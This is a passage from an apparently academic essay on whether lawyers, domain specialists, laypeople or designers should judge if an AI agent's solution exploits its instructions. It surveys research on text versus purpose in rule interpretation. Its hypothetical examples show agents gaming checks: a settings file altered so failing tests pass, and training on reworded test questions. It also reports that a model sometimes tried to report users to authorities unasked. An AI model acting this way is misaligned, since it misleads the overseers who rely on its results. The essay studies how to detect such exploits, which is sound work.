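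These findings are compatible with those of Hannikainen and colleagues. Legal experts can discount their moral views more than laypeople do and still be influenced by them, and most of these experiments tested judges without a lay group for comparison. The experiments also didn't set a rule's text against its purpose. The father with the false visa was sympathetic, but letting him off wouldn't have served the purpose of a law against forgery. The experiments do cast doubt on whether a legal panel would apply the words mechanically, and whether its members could accurately report what had influenced them.

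An AI agent is probably a less sympathetic defendant than a father with a sick child, so this weakness may matter less when a panel scores software. The panel might still react to the company that built the agent, or to the cause the agent's work serves. The members' written reasons would be an unreliable check for this, since the judges in the war-crimes case gave respectable legal reasons for decisions influenced by the defendant's personal characteristics. Designers could learn more by giving different members the same solution with an irrelevant detail changed, such as the company's name, and comparing the verdicts.

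### Whether law students can represent lawyers

Judges and practising lawyers are expensive and hard to recruit, so researchers often use law students instead. A company assembling a legal panel would be tempted to do the same. Whether students are a fair substitute depends on when lawyers acquire the habits the panel needs.

Dan Kahan, David Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?*, compared how 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the American public interpreted statutes in cases with politically charged facts. One question was whether people who had left water containers in the desert had broken a law against littering. The water was for migrants crossing the border in one version and for workers building a border fence in the other. Views on immigration have nothing to do with whether a water container is litter, but the public's answers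 varied with their cultural and political values. The students' answers varied with them too, though slightly less, while those of the judges and lawyers did not.

A lack of political views doesn't explain this, since the judges were as divided on climate change and on legalising marijuana as their values would suggest. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience protect people from political bias when they reason about law, but not about other things. Selection into law school is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the students had already been selected and still differed from the lawyers. This doesn't rule out later selection, when some graduates leave the law and others become judges.

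Students therefore seem to be poor substitutes for lawyers when a case touches on politics. The evidence is thinner for the choice between text and purpose. The trained volunteers in the four-rule experiment were mostly students, and they were hardly more textualist than the others. Textualism may also take years of practice to develop, or legal training may have little effect on judgements about rules as simple as a ban on shoes, and the result fits both explanations equally well. A study that finds no difference between law students and laypeople is weak evidence about judges, and a company that recruits students shouldn't expect the strengths or weaknesses of a panel of judges.

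Politics rarely affects a dispute about a tests folder, but it could easily affect one about an instruction to summarise the news without taking sides. Practising lawyers might judge the news dispute better than students or laypeople, assuming they treat the instruction as they treat a statute. Kahan and colleagues found that lawyers' resistance to bias was limited to legal reasoning, and a one-line instruction to an AI system doesn't look much like law. A lawyer who reads it as a workplace request may judge it much as a layperson would, with more attention to what the writer probably wanted and less protection from her own opinions. She might become more textualist if the form in front of her used words such as "violation" and "provision".

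### A legal panel and the coding agent

In the coding example, case (b) was the corrected spelling mistake in the tests folder, and case (c) was the altered settings file that makes failing tests appear to pass. If legal experts are more textualist than laypeople, more of them will call (b) a violation and fewer will call (c) one. Designers who wanted the tests to stay reliable would, on reflection, call (c) a violation but not (b).

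A modest difference between individuals can make a large difference to a panel's verdict. Suppose that volunteers like those in the four-rule experiment would judge (b) and (c) as they judged the other rules, and that lawyers would be ten percentage points more textualist in each case, a figure invented for illustration. The table shows the results for panels of nine people who vote independently.

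| Result | Four-rule volunteers | Lawyers, if ten points more textualist |
|---|---|---|
| A member calls the spelling correction in (b) a violation | 62% | 72% |
| The majority calls it a violation | 77% | 92% |
| A member calls the altered settings in (c) a violation | 22% | 12% |
| The majority calls it a violation | 3% | 0.2% |
| At least two of the nine call it a violation | 62% | 30% |

On (b), the legal panel would reject the harmless edit in most of the cases where the volunteers would accept it. On (c), both panels would nearly always miss the exploit if the majority decided. If the designers instead looked into every solution that at least two members objected to, the volunteers would flag the altered settings file about twice as often as the lawyers. If 4% of volunteers object to an act that violates neither text nor purpose, as in the experiment, a panel of nine volunteers would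 raise a false alarm about 5% of the time.

The legal panel's strictness about (b) would help if the designers had wanted a firm boundary, for instance because another team was working in the folder. A legal panel is a reasonable choice if designers want the system to follow an instruction's wording even when departing from it seems sensible.

For other instructions, the designers could ask the lawyers to judge by the purpose. But lawyers may mean something different by "purpose" than the designers do. In four experiments with laypeople and lawyers, *Purposes in law and in life* found that people did not treat a law's purpose as identical to the intentions that originally led to it. That makes sense for a statute that has outlived its drafters. But a lawyer who looks for the most sensible purpose of an AI instruction may settle on one that its designers never had.

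Legal training also doesn't help a panel understand the facts. A lawyer who doesn't know that a settings file can make a failed test look like a pass may see nothing wrong with (c), even if she is willing to look beyond the words.

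## The view that specialists in a field know what its rules are for

The case for domain specialists is that they may recognise a purpose that lawyers and laypeople would miss. People who have worked under a field's rules for years know what used to go wrong without them, how colleagues get round them and which breaches do harm. This knowledge is harder to pass on to a lawyer than what a settings file does to a test report, which a designer could explain in one sentence.

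Suppose designers ask an AI agent to train a small model that answers chemistry questions. They will score the model on a set of test questions, and they tell the agent not to train it on them. The agent rewords every test question and trains the model on the reworded versions. This follows the text of the instruction, and a layperson may see nothing wrong with it, since students prepare for exams by practising on similar questions. A machine-learning researcher would probably object at once, because the designers wanted the score to measure how well the model answers new questions.

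The same researcher might forgive a breach that troubles other people. Suppose the agent trains the model on the test questions to improve it for customers, but only after the designers have recorded the final score. This breaks the wording of the instruction, but the score still means what the designers wanted it to mean. If specialists generally judge like this, they would suit a technical objective better than legal experts, who tend to favour the text, according to Georgetown Law.

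### The division of linguistic labour

Specialists also have a claim to say what the text means. Most people can't tell a beech from an elm, yet they use both words and mean different trees by them. *Disagreement and Deference* (2003) discusses this example, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam used to argue for a *division of linguistic labour*. Ordinary speakers can use a word meaningfully, he argued, because they defer to people who know exactly what it applies to. If this extends to rules, a layperson who reads "test set" in an instruction should take it to mean whatever machine-learning researchers mean by it, even if she couldn't say what that is.

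In *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People*, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2023) examined whether laypeople defer in this way when they read laws. Across five studies with 4,365 participants, Americans regularly took terms in a law to have technical legal meanings, not the everyday ones that many textualist judges expect them to find. They believed that legal experts know what the words of a law mean, and they accepted those experts' interpretations. They also deferred about technical meanings, and one study found that people can do so while being competent to use the term themselves. Participants considered both whether a term was ordinary or legal and whether it appeared in a law.

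Ordinary readers might expect a technical text to have technical meanings, so a panel of engineers who read an instruction in its technical sense may not be overriding them. But much of this evidence concerns legal experts and legal terms. People who defer to lawyers about a statute might not defer to engineers about an instruction in plain English.

Laypeople's deference to experts also doesn't show that the experts deserve it. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. Jargon made explanations harder to understand but more satisfying, because participants assumed that it filled gaps in the explanation. If engineers and laypeople confer on one panel, the laypeople's votes may just repeat the engineers' verdict.

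It matters which experts a designer asks, because fields disagree about what some shared words mean. Chin (2017) collected definitions from lawyers and scientists and found that the two groups disagreed about the meanings of certain terms. A machine-learning program could reliably tell which group had written a definition.

Putnam's argument is about words, so it doesn't show that specialists have special authority over purposes. Canale (2021), in *The Opacity of Law*, imagines a judge who must decide whether a ban on a substance called XYZ covers a product called Psidax. A panel of experts appointed by the judge reports that Psidax is XYZ, and the ban then applies by simple logic. The experts have settled the case without considering why the law bans XYZ. Suppose the law bans XYZ because it is poisonous to inhale, but Psidax is a solid block that gives off no dust or fumes. The experts'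 finding would be correct, but it would lead the judge to condemn a text-only violation.

According to *The Semantic deference in trial*, lawyers have traditionally confined experts to questions of fact and would find it odd for a judge to ask a chemist whether an act was illegal. Specialists on an AI panel would also have to decide whether an act breaks a rule.

Technical usage and purpose also supported different results in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had searched a police database for money. He had permission to use the database, but only for police work, and the US Supreme Court had to decide whether he had exceeded his authorised access to a computer. As Tobia and colleagues recount, Justice Barrett's majority opinion treated "access" as a technical term, while Justice Thomas argued in dissent that the ordinary meaning should prevail and led to the opposite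 result. In the technical sense, roughly, a user accesses part of a system by getting into it, so a person with a valid login doesn't exceed his access by having a bad motive.

A computer scientist could confirm that usage, but knowing about computers doesn't settle whether it serves the law's purpose. That depends on whether Congress wanted only to stop people from breaking into computers or also to stop them from misusing what they found there.

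### Tax officers, lawyers and business owners

There is little evidence on how specialists weigh text against purpose. The Experimental Philosophy Blog points out that experimenters have studied legal experts and ordinary people, but that nurses, teachers and municipal officials interpret law too, often through contracts and checklists. Tax is a useful exception, because the people who collect it, advise on it and pay it all deal with the same rules.

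Kirchler, Maciejovsky and Schneider (2003), in *Everyday representations of tax avoidance, tax evasion, and tax flight*, recruited 252 people from four groups. Each participant read about someone who reduced a tax bill through evasion, avoidance or flight, and wrote down whatever came to mind. Evasion is illegal (for example, under-reporting income), avoidance is legal (for example, using a loophole), and flight means relocating a business only to save tax. Kirchler and colleagues describe tax flight as keeping to the letter of the law while undermining the policy behind it, which makes it a purpose-only violation.

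Participants then rated the fairness of tax avoidance, tax flight and tax evasion from 1 (unfair) to 9 (fair). Avoidance averaged 8.2, flight 6.3 and evasion 2.9, and every group rated avoidance highest and evasion lowest. So participants placed flight, which violates only the law's purpose, closer to avoidance than to evasion. Their free associations were somewhat harsher on flight, since a statistical analysis of them placed it as legal but immoral.

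Participants also took a ten-question test on Austrian tax law. The last column of the table gives the correlation between test scores and fairness ratings within each group, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

| Group | People | Average test score | Fairness ratings compared with the other groups | Members who knew more about tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax officers | 75 | 94% | All three less fair | Thought evasion less fair (−0.24) |
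| Business students | 82 | 88% | No distinctive pattern reported | No correlation reported |
| Business lawyers | 56 | 80% | No distinctive pattern reported | Thought avoidance fairer (0.56) |
| Small business owners | 39 | 51% | Flight fairer | Thought avoidance fairer (0.33) |

The officers' answers could support the case for specialists, since the people who knew the rules best were the least tolerant of ways round them. But the officers might also be less tolerant because they collect taxes for a living or, as Kirchler and colleagues suggest, because they have high moral standards. The study can't separate these explanations. Knowledge of tax law is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because across the full sample test scores were unrelated to how fair people thought either avoidance or evasion was.

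In three of the groups, people who knew more about tax tended to favour the view that suited their group's work. This counts against the idea that expertise leads everyone towards the same view of a rule, though it doesn't show that learning about tax changed anyone's mind, since a lawyer who already approves of avoidance may study tax harder. The test was also a poor measure of the relevant knowledge. It asked for facts such as the top rate of income tax and what a receipt must include, and a person could answer every question without knowing why parliament had passed any of the rules.

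Participants rated how fair each scheme was, not whether it complied with the law. "Tax avoidance" also covers both deductions that lawmakers want people to claim and loopholes they never noticed. Only the loopholes let people violate the law's purpose without violating its text, so the high rating for avoidance doesn't show what tax officers or lawyers think of such exploits.

Specialists may also be less forgiving of an AI agent than of a taxpayer, because many people believe they have a right to pay no more tax than the law requires.

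### Three groups of readers and the same privacy policies

Specialists may disagree about the text before they consider its purpose. In *Disagreeable Privacy Policies* (2015), Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues asked three groups to read the privacy policies of shopping, news and entertainment companies and answer nine questions about how each company collected, used and kept data. The groups were privacy experts, graduate students in law and public policy at three American universities, whom the researchers called "knowledgeable users", and crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online and stood in for typical internet users.

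The experts, students and crowd workers all understood some statements about collecting and deleting data in the same way, but they disagreed about others, particularly those on sharing data. The experts disagreed with both other groups and with each other. The students' training evidently didn't make them read policies as the experts did, which suggests that knowing the field changes how people read its documents.

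That doesn't mean the experts' readings were more accurate, since the companies that wrote the policies took no part. Reidenberg and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. A designer whose instruction is ambiguous might replace a divided lay panel with specialists and find that they disagree too.

Laypeople did better in *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Websites' Privacy Policies* (2016), which compared crowd workers' answers about these policies with those of skilled annotators. A correction to the paper put the crowd workers' accuracy at 92–98%. The comparison used a measure of agreement to choose which answers to include, so it may have left out some of the hardest passages. Still, specialists may add little on many routine questions about wording.

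Both privacy studies tested only how people read a document's words, as Martínez's did, so neither shows how privacy experts would judge an exploit.

### Self-interest and tolerance

The obvious objection to relying on specialists is that many of them have a stake in how people read their field's rules. Alex Davies and colleagues studied such a stake in Estonia and summarise their work in *Law's Many Users*, a University of Tartu book of conference abstracts. Road owners there pay private firms to keep roads up to a legal standard in winter. If the owner pays a fixed sum, a strict reading of the standard gets the owner more work for the money, while a lenient one leaves the firm more profit. In experiments, these incentives could bias how people interpreted two clauses in the rules.

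A defender of specialists can reply that a person's stake comes from their job, not their expertise. The road owner and the contractor may know equally well why snow needs clearing, but their interests are opposed. Similarly, *Taxpayers' subjective concepts of taxes, tax evasion, and tax avoidance* reports that attitudes differ between occupational groups and that self-employed entrepreneurs view taxes less favourably. Designers can therefore look for software engineers who gain nothing from the agent's score. They could also combine specialists with opposing interests, although their biases will cancel out only if they are about equally strong.

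People who are personally affected by a rule don't necessarily react to it more emotionally. Kirchler and colleagues suggest that tax officers and business owners were more emotionally involved than students, but the averages they report indicate the opposite. About 35% of the officers' associations were neutral, compared with 17% of the students'.

Specialists may also recognise a purpose and still feel unable to act on it. A Finnish law of 2021 aimed partly to improve the position of foreigners who pick wild berries for companies, but it left them without employee status. In another abstract from the University of Tartu conference, Johanna Vanto and colleagues describe how labour inspectors visited the pickers' camps and concluded that they had no authority over wages or working hours. The inspectors may well have been right about the law. A specialist's verdict can therefore reflect the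 limits of an official role as well as an understanding of what a rule is for.

A second objection is that specialists learn which breaches of the rules their colleagues tolerate, and neutral recruitment doesn't answer it. At the same conference Krete Paal, who runs a company that sells data-protection software, argued that product managers and engineers reinterpret the European Union's data-protection law to fit their deadlines and business models. This is a practitioner's impression, not an experimental result, but if it is right, engineers at unrelated firms could have the same bias.

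Some machine-learning researchers have a habit that could cause this problem. They train several versions of a model, score each on the test questions and report the best result. They haven't trained any version on the test questions, but the best of several scores is partly luck, so it exaggerates how well the model will do on new questions. A researcher who considers this normal might excuse an agent that does the same.

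The best defence of such tolerance is that it often comes from knowing which breaches matter, as when an engineer accepts the corrected spelling mistake in a test file. Choosing the best of three models by test score may also do little harm. But an agent can train and score thousands of versions, and choosing among that many could make the score nearly worthless. A specialist who has only seen people do this with a few versions at a time may not notice when it starts to defeat the purpose of the test.

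## The view that only the designers can say what they meant

Specialists know what their field's rules are usually for, but designers can have an unusual reason for a particular instruction. Suppose a company's web page of grain prices takes six seconds to load, and the designers tell an AI agent to get the loading time under two seconds. The agent saves a copy of the page every hour and shows visitors the latest copy. Engineers often speed up websites this way, so a panel of them would probably approve. But the instruction doesn't mention that the designers plan to let customers trade at the listed prices, or that they already rejected saved copies because an hour-old price could cost somebody a lot of money.

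The argument that only the designers can judge such a case runs as follows.

1. Whether the saved copies are an exploit depends on what the designers meant by the instruction.
2. The designers know things about what they meant that the text does not record, such as which alternatives they rejected and how they plan to use the system.
3. A panel that has only the text and the solution lacks this knowledge.
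4. So if the panel and the designers disagree about whether a solution is an exploit, the panel is wrong. Its verdict is at best evidence of theirs.

Someone who thinks an instruction means whatever its audience would reasonably take it to mean may not care about exploits in this sense. Anyone who does care could reply that the designers can share what they know, since one sentence about trading would be enough for the engineers to see the problem. But designers can't brief a panel on everything, and they may not realise which facts matter until they see a solution. The conclusion that the panel must be wrong is more doubtful, because it assumes that the designers meant something definite and can report it accurately.

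### What a designer thought, says and would say

People who ask what a designer meant may want to know what she was thinking when she wrote the instruction, what she says on first seeing the solution, or what she would conclude about it after careful thought.

A designer's first reaction can differ from her considered judgment. Suppose the designer of the grain page was hoping the agent would fix a slow database, so she never thought about saved copies. She may welcome the faster page, then reject the solution once a colleague points out that the prices are up to an hour old. A first reaction can also be too harsh, for example if the agent fixes the database in a programming language she dislikes.

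She knows best what she was thinking when she wrote the instruction, although she may misremember it. She has less of an advantage in predicting her own considered verdict. A colleague who knows the company's plans could probably predict that she would reject hour-old prices, and might do so better than she could in a hurry. So the argument from private knowledge is strong when a case depends on the team's reasons and plans, but weaker when everybody knows those and the difficulty is applying them to an unexpected solution.

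### Drafters in Congress

If rule-makers know things that readers miss, interviews with them should reveal some of those things. For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) interviewed 137 congressional staff, nearly all lawyers, who help draft American federal laws. They asked each one 171 questions, many about the canons that judges use.

One canon tells judges to assume that no word in a statute is redundant. Most of the drafters (62%) knew it by name, but many said they repeat themselves anyway, to be sure of covering everything or because a senator or lobbyist wants to see a particular word. In one example, a bill already covered "medical service providers", and drafters added "hospitals" to satisfy interested groups. A judge who assumed that "hospitals" must add something could conclude that hospitals are not medical service providers, and so exclude them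 from another section that mentions only providers. As Gluck and Bressman note, this is probably the opposite of what the drafters wanted, and the judge could not tell that from the text.

The table compares several assumptions that judges make with what the drafters told them.

| What judges may assume | What drafters said |
|---|---|
| Every word adds something | 18% said this rarely applies, and another 45% said only sometimes |
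| A word has one meaning throughout a statute | Over 93% called this the goal, but many said that separate committees write different parts |
| A word has one meaning across unrelated statutes | 9% said that drafters often or always intend this |
| Drafters use words as dictionaries define them | Over 50% said drafters never or rarely use a dictionary, and 15% said always or often |
| Items in a list relate to one another | 71% said always or often |
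| A list excludes whatever it leaves out | 33% said always or often, and 10% said rarely or never |

Judges guessed some of these drafting habits well and others badly. Most drafters wrote lists of related things, as judges expect under one canon, although 85% of drafters didn't recognise the canon's Latin name. Readers can evidently learn something about how rule-makers write without asking them.

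The survey may suggest that judges understand drafters' lists better than the public does. Martínez found that most laypeople and lawyers disagreed with courts that had used a similar canon to narrow a general word in a list. If drafters usually write lists of related things, the courts may have been closer to what the drafters meant. This is only a hint, because the drafters answered a broad question about lists and didn't consider those disputes.

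The drafters were volunteers from a population of about 650, and they tended to be older and to have attended more prestigious law schools than their colleagues. They described their general habits, but nobody asked them whether a particular action complied with a law they had written, which is the kind of question designers have to answer when they see a solution. A two-line instruction to an AI agent is also subject to less lobbying than an act of Congress. Still, the judges in the hospital example lacked knowledge of how the text came about, and an AI team has that kind of knowledge about its own instructions.

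Congress records some of what it meant in committee reports and other documents from a bill's progress, known as legislative history, and 92% of the drafters thought this history useful for courts. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that AI developers leave no similar record when they write a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language for training a model. In the method they examine, a model judges which of two answers better fits a principle, using the principle's wording but with no account of why anyone chose it.

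### Speakers who think they have been understood

Designers might not keep records if they think their instructions are already clear. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' Overestimation of Their Effectiveness*, tested how well people can tell whether others have understood them. According to the Chicago Maroon, a University of Chicago newspaper, 40 speakers each read 16 ambiguous sentences to a listener, who had to guess which meaning the experimenters had told the speaker to convey. One sentence was "Angela killed the man with the gun", in which either person could have had the gun.

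Speakers thought their listeners had understood them 72% of the time, but the listeners had actually understood 61% of the time. If a sentence has only two plausible meanings, random guessing is right about half the time, so the speakers' efforts added little. According to *Illusion of Transparency*, an essay on this research, speakers believed they had succeeded in 46% of the cases where the listener misunderstood, but believed they had failed in only 12% of the cases where the listener understood.

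This experiment has an advantage over comparisons between groups of readers because it had a correct answer, the meaning the speaker was trying to convey. Any other guess was wrong, however natural. Sincere, competent readers can therefore often miss an author's meaning, at least when the words allow more than one reading. The experimenters deliberately chose ambiguous sentences, so the 39% failure rate would be far too high an estimate for ordinary instructions.

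Speakers may overestimate how well they are understood partly because they can hear the emphasis they are putting on certain words. The University of Chicago Chronicle reports that they did so less when the ambiguity was in a single word, perhaps because they realised that tone of voice couldn't resolve it. People who write instructions may still make the same mistake, because another experiment found a similar effect without tone of voice. In this experiment, described in *Illusion of Transparency*, participants read about a man who leaves a friend a message calling a restaurant "marvelous". When they knew that he had eaten badly, 59% thought the friend would detect sarcasm, compared with 3% when they knew that he had eaten well, even though the friend had the same words to go on in both cases.

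Some of the error seems to come from being the speaker. Keysar and Henly told another 37 people what the speakers meant and played them the recordings. These overhearers estimated that listeners had understood 56% of the time, a little below the true figure. Designers who want to know whether an outsider will understand an instruction might do better to ask a colleague who knows its purpose but did not write it.

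Panel members can be overconfident as well. *Illusions of understanding*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes a similar experiment with Chinese phrases. Listeners thought they had identified the intended meaning 85% of the time, which was 41 percentage points too high. Familiar language can make this worse. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated their grasp of a speaker's intent more with Spanish than with a Chinese dialect, because they felt more confident. By analogy, an engineer may be too sure that she understands another team's instruction because she knows all the words in it.

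Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, found that readers also overestimate how many people share their reading. If designers make the same mistake about their own instructions, they will see no need to explain them to a panel.

These experiments support the claim that designers know something about their meaning that readers may not. They also show that authors are poor judges of what their words convey to others. For example, a designer can know that she never meant to allow saved copies but wrongly believe that the instruction made this clear.

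### Why designers may be unreliable

Designers may never have considered the case in front of them. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, quotes Hart on two handicaps that rule-makers face, "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim". The designer of the grain page is ignorant of fact because she doesn't know which solutions the agent will find. Her aim may also be indeterminate, because she has never had to decide whether one-minute-old prices are acceptable if the page loads instantly. If she decides later that one minute is too long, it would be misleading to say she is reporting what she always meant.

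Rule-makers sometimes knowingly leave such questions open. Among the drafters Gluck and Bressman surveyed, 77% said that laws are ambiguous partly because the people writing them don't know the best answer. Vague principles for AI systems may also surprise their designers. A paper by He and colleagues discusses a principle that told a model to prefer the response "less risky for humanity in the long run". It notes that Anthropic, an AI company, found that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for seriously immoral conduct, although the company had not explicitly told it to. He and colleagues do not claim that a vague principle caused this behaviour. But designers could easily approve such wording without ever discussing whether a model should contact the police.

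Designers may also disagree with one another. Nearly all the congressional drafters (99%) said that the need for consensus makes laws ambiguous, since people who want different things can vote for the same words if they read them differently. Most drafters also said that elected members work on policy and leave the wording to staff, so the person who chose a word may not be the person whose policy it serves. In a second article on the survey, Bressman and Gluck call statutes "a 'They' and not an 'It'" in one heading, and describe how staffing, procedure and the structure of Congress influence the details of a law.

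Many legal scholars doubt that a legislature has any shared intention about a disputed case. Manning (2015) called the survey's findings illuminating but concluded that they don't remove this doubt. The doubt is less serious for four engineers, who can meet and settle a question, but more serious for a document like the one produced by Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles for a model. Developers then reworded the statements that won enough support. It isn't obvious whether the "designers" of a principle are the people who proposed it, those who voted for it or the developers who wrote the final version.

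Even a small team can lack a common purpose. One designer of the grain page may have wanted faster loading to please customers, another to cut the cost of running the website, and a third to meet a target in a contract. Saved copies might fully satisfy the second and third designers. The team might then accept them by two votes to one, but the vote could not reveal the purpose of the instruction, because the designers never shared one.

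Once designers have seen a result, they may change their account of what they meant without noticing. *Illusion of Transparency* links this to *hindsight bias*, people's tendency to think an outcome they already know about was easy to predict, even when they have been warned about the bias. It also describes an experiment with the obsolete idiom "the goose hangs high". Experimenters told some participants that it meant the future looks good, and others that it meant the future looks gloomy. Each group thought an uninformed listener would likely arrive at the meaning that group had been given. A designer who has just learned why saved copies are harmful might similarly come to think the instruction obviously excluded them. But the participants were judging how clear someone else's phrase was, so the experiment doesn't show how often people misremember their own intentions.

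Designers can have a financial reason to revise their account too. They gain by calling the saved copies a clever solution if they need the faster page for a product launch, and by calling the same copies cheating if they want a refund from the agent's supplier. In the Estonian road experiments, people's interests could bias how they read a rule that someone else had written. Designers who interpret their own instruction have more freedom, because others can't easily contradict them about what they were thinking.

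Designers also make mistakes when they turn a purpose into an objective. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed experts writing reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour during training. Experts wrote faulty ones, partly because they scored each action by how good it seemed on its own, while training maximises the total score. For example, a delivery robot might earn a point for every second it spends near the customer's door and ten points for handing over the parcel. Both rewards seem sensible, but the robot will earn more by waiting outside for a minute than by delivering promptly. Designers who write such a formula have misjudged what it rewards, though they still know that they want the parcel delivered.

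He and colleagues found a similar problem in objectives written in ordinary language, where some principles were too vague to follow and others contradicted each other. They also showed that rewriting ambiguous rules could make a panel of interpreters more consistent across 5,000 scenarios. A consistent panel can still share a bias, so someone who knows the purpose has to check the new wording.

### Why a fallible standard can still be the standard

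Despite these failings, the purpose of an instruction is still that of the person who gave it. Someone who writes "milk" on a shopping list for her husband may forget whether she meant oat milk, or may claim that she did because she is annoyed with him. Whether he bought the wrong milk depends on what she wanted, not on what the neighbours would say in a survey.

This reply depends on separating the designers' considered verdict from what they happen to say. The considered verdict is the standard, and both the designers' statements and a panel's verdict are evidence of it. The designers' statements are usually better evidence because designers know more, but they can be worse when the designers are rushed, misinformed or about to lose a bonus. Suppose several engineers read the grain team's notes and all conclude that the team had ruled out saved copies. If the only people who disagree are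 the designers who need to launch on Friday, the engineers are probably a better guide to what those designers would say after honest reflection.

Designers can make their statements more reliable by writing down the alternatives they rejected, and their reasons, before the agent starts work. They can also judge a few invented solutions before they know which answer will suit them. If each designer does this alone, the answers will also show whether the team agrees. A dated record makes it harder for designers to claim afterwards that they had always wanted the opposite, though it doesn't settle what they would say about a solution that nobody imagined.

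The reply works less well when reflection doesn't produce a stable answer. The designer of the grain page might accept one-minute-old prices if she hears about the speed first and reject them if she hears about the risk first. Or the team might remain split however long it talks. In such cases, the designers have no verdict for a panel to get right or wrong. They can still decide how to score the solution, but they will be choosing what they want from now on, and they may reasonably ask outsiders to help.

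## Whether laypeople apply the rule-maker's purpose or their own morals

Irish law requires an applicant for citizenship to have spent a year in "continuous residence" in the country. In 2019 the High Court decided that even a day trip abroad would interrupt the year, and it ruled against Roderick Jones, an Australian applicant. The Court of Appeal called this reading "overly literal" and allowed up to six weeks of foreign travel. Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues point out in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (2023) that the appeal judges didn't explain why they departed from the literal wording. They may have been following the legislature's reason for the requirement, or their own sense of what is reasonable to ask of an applicant.

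A lay panel's verdicts can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose its members excuse the corrected spelling mistake in the tests folder and condemn the altered settings file. They may have worked out what the designers wanted, or they may have thought only that the first act harmed nobody and the second was dishonest. If they judged by their own morals, the panel can stand in for the designers only as long as the two groups' morals match.

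The view that readers agree enough for a panel depends on laypeople applying the rule-maker's purpose. If they apply their own morals instead, agreement among the panel's members mostly reflects a shared moral outlook, which can be a shared bias. According to Flanagan and colleagues, earlier experiments couldn't separate the two explanations because they gave every rule a decent purpose. For example, a guest who walks mud across a clean floor defeats the host's purpose and also behaves badly, so both explanations predict that people will object.

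### Good purposes and evil ones

Flanagan and colleagues ran six experiments, with 2,473 participants by their count. Only the first compared good purposes with bad ones.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 students in an introductory law course in Ireland | Whether the rule's purpose was good or evil |
| 2 | 168 students in introductory courses in Ireland | Whether the person had done something else wrong |
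| 3 | 213 online workers | The same, with separate questions about blame |
| 4 | 359 online workers | How long people had to answer |
| 5 | 404 online workers | Whether the purpose was easy to guess, and whether the person knew it |
| 6 | 1,204 online workers | How long people had to answer, whether the purpose was easy to guess, and whether the case said that the person knew it |

Study 1 used four rules, each with two possible purposes. A power plant admitted only trained staff to its control room, either to prevent accidents or to keep inhumane radiation research secret. A king set a speed limit of 30 km/h, either to make the roads safer or to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. A third rule banned touching anyone outside the home, either to avoid a virus or to preserve a family's "racial purity". The fourth banned using firearms near wild boar, either to protect an endangered species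 or to suppress an indigenous community's rite of passage.

Suppose a human rights activist completes the training and enters the control room where the plant is hiding its research. He has followed the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose. People who apply the rule-maker's purpose should say he violated the rule, while people who apply their own morals should say he didn't. Participants rated such cases from 1 (strongly disagree that the person violated the rule) to 7 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings across the four rules.

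| What the act violates | Good purpose | Evil purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Text and purpose | 6.25 | 4.78 |
| Text only | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Purpose only | 3.96 | 2.30 |
| Neither | 1.62 | 1.83 |

Violating a good purpose raised the ratings by about 2.0 points, while violating an evil one raised them by 0.35. The smaller effect was not statistically significant, but the sample was small enough that the true effect could be as large as about 0.8. Participants knew each rule's purpose, so ignorance of the purpose doesn't explain the difference.

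However, participants still tended to judge that people had broken an evil rule when they violated its text as well as its purpose, even though those people had done the right thing. The average rating was 4.78, above the midpoint of the scale. Participants seem to have set the evil purpose aside and judged by the text.

Participants also rated whether each person had done "a bad thing". Flanagan and colleagues used these answers in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Violating a good purpose raised ratings of rule violation about 1.7 points more than violating an evil one did, and disapproval accounted for all of that difference in the analysis. This fits the idea that people first disapprove of an act and then call it a violation. But the researchers didn't manipulate disapproval directly, and participants reported it only after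 judging all the cases. Participants might have disapproved of someone because they had already decided that the person broke a safety rule.

The students in Study 1 had a little legal training, so they weren't quite laypeople. This probably doesn't undermine the result, since legal experts in the survey by Hannikainen and colleagues were more likely than laypeople to set their moral views aside, though the figures might have differed outside Ireland. The Stanford Encyclopedia's 2025 entry reports the contrast between good and bad purposes as a finding of the field, citing Flanagan and colleagues. Their evidence on evil purposes is one experiment with 127 students, and it would be useful for somebody else to repeat it with ordinary adults.

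### Blame and sympathy

People might also react to an offender's character, which has nothing to do with the rule-maker's purpose. In Study 2, all the rules had good purposes, and Flanagan and colleagues varied whether the offender had done something else wrong. In one scenario, a city bans dogs from restaurants because unruly pets have been spoiling meals, and a blind customer brings in a well-behaved guide dog. The customer either looks after the dog properly or carries it in an uncomfortable carrier after an operation.

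Across the four rules, misconduct unrelated to a rule's text or purpose, such as cruelty to a quiet dog, raised the average rating for text-only violations from 2.6 to 4.4. For purpose-only violations, such as bringing in a badly behaved monkey, the average rose from 3.1 to 3.5, which could have been chance.

Participants in Study 2 answered only one question, and some may have said the cruel owner broke the rule only because they disapproved of the owner. Study 3 therefore included a separate question about blame. It also specified that the city's constitution gave lawmakers unlimited power and didn't mention individual rights, to keep participants from assuming that an immoral law was invalid. The effect on text-only violations shrank to about 0.7 points but didn't disappear. Since asking about blame can change how people judge rule-breaking, a panel's form should probably include a separate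 question about whether the act was wrong.

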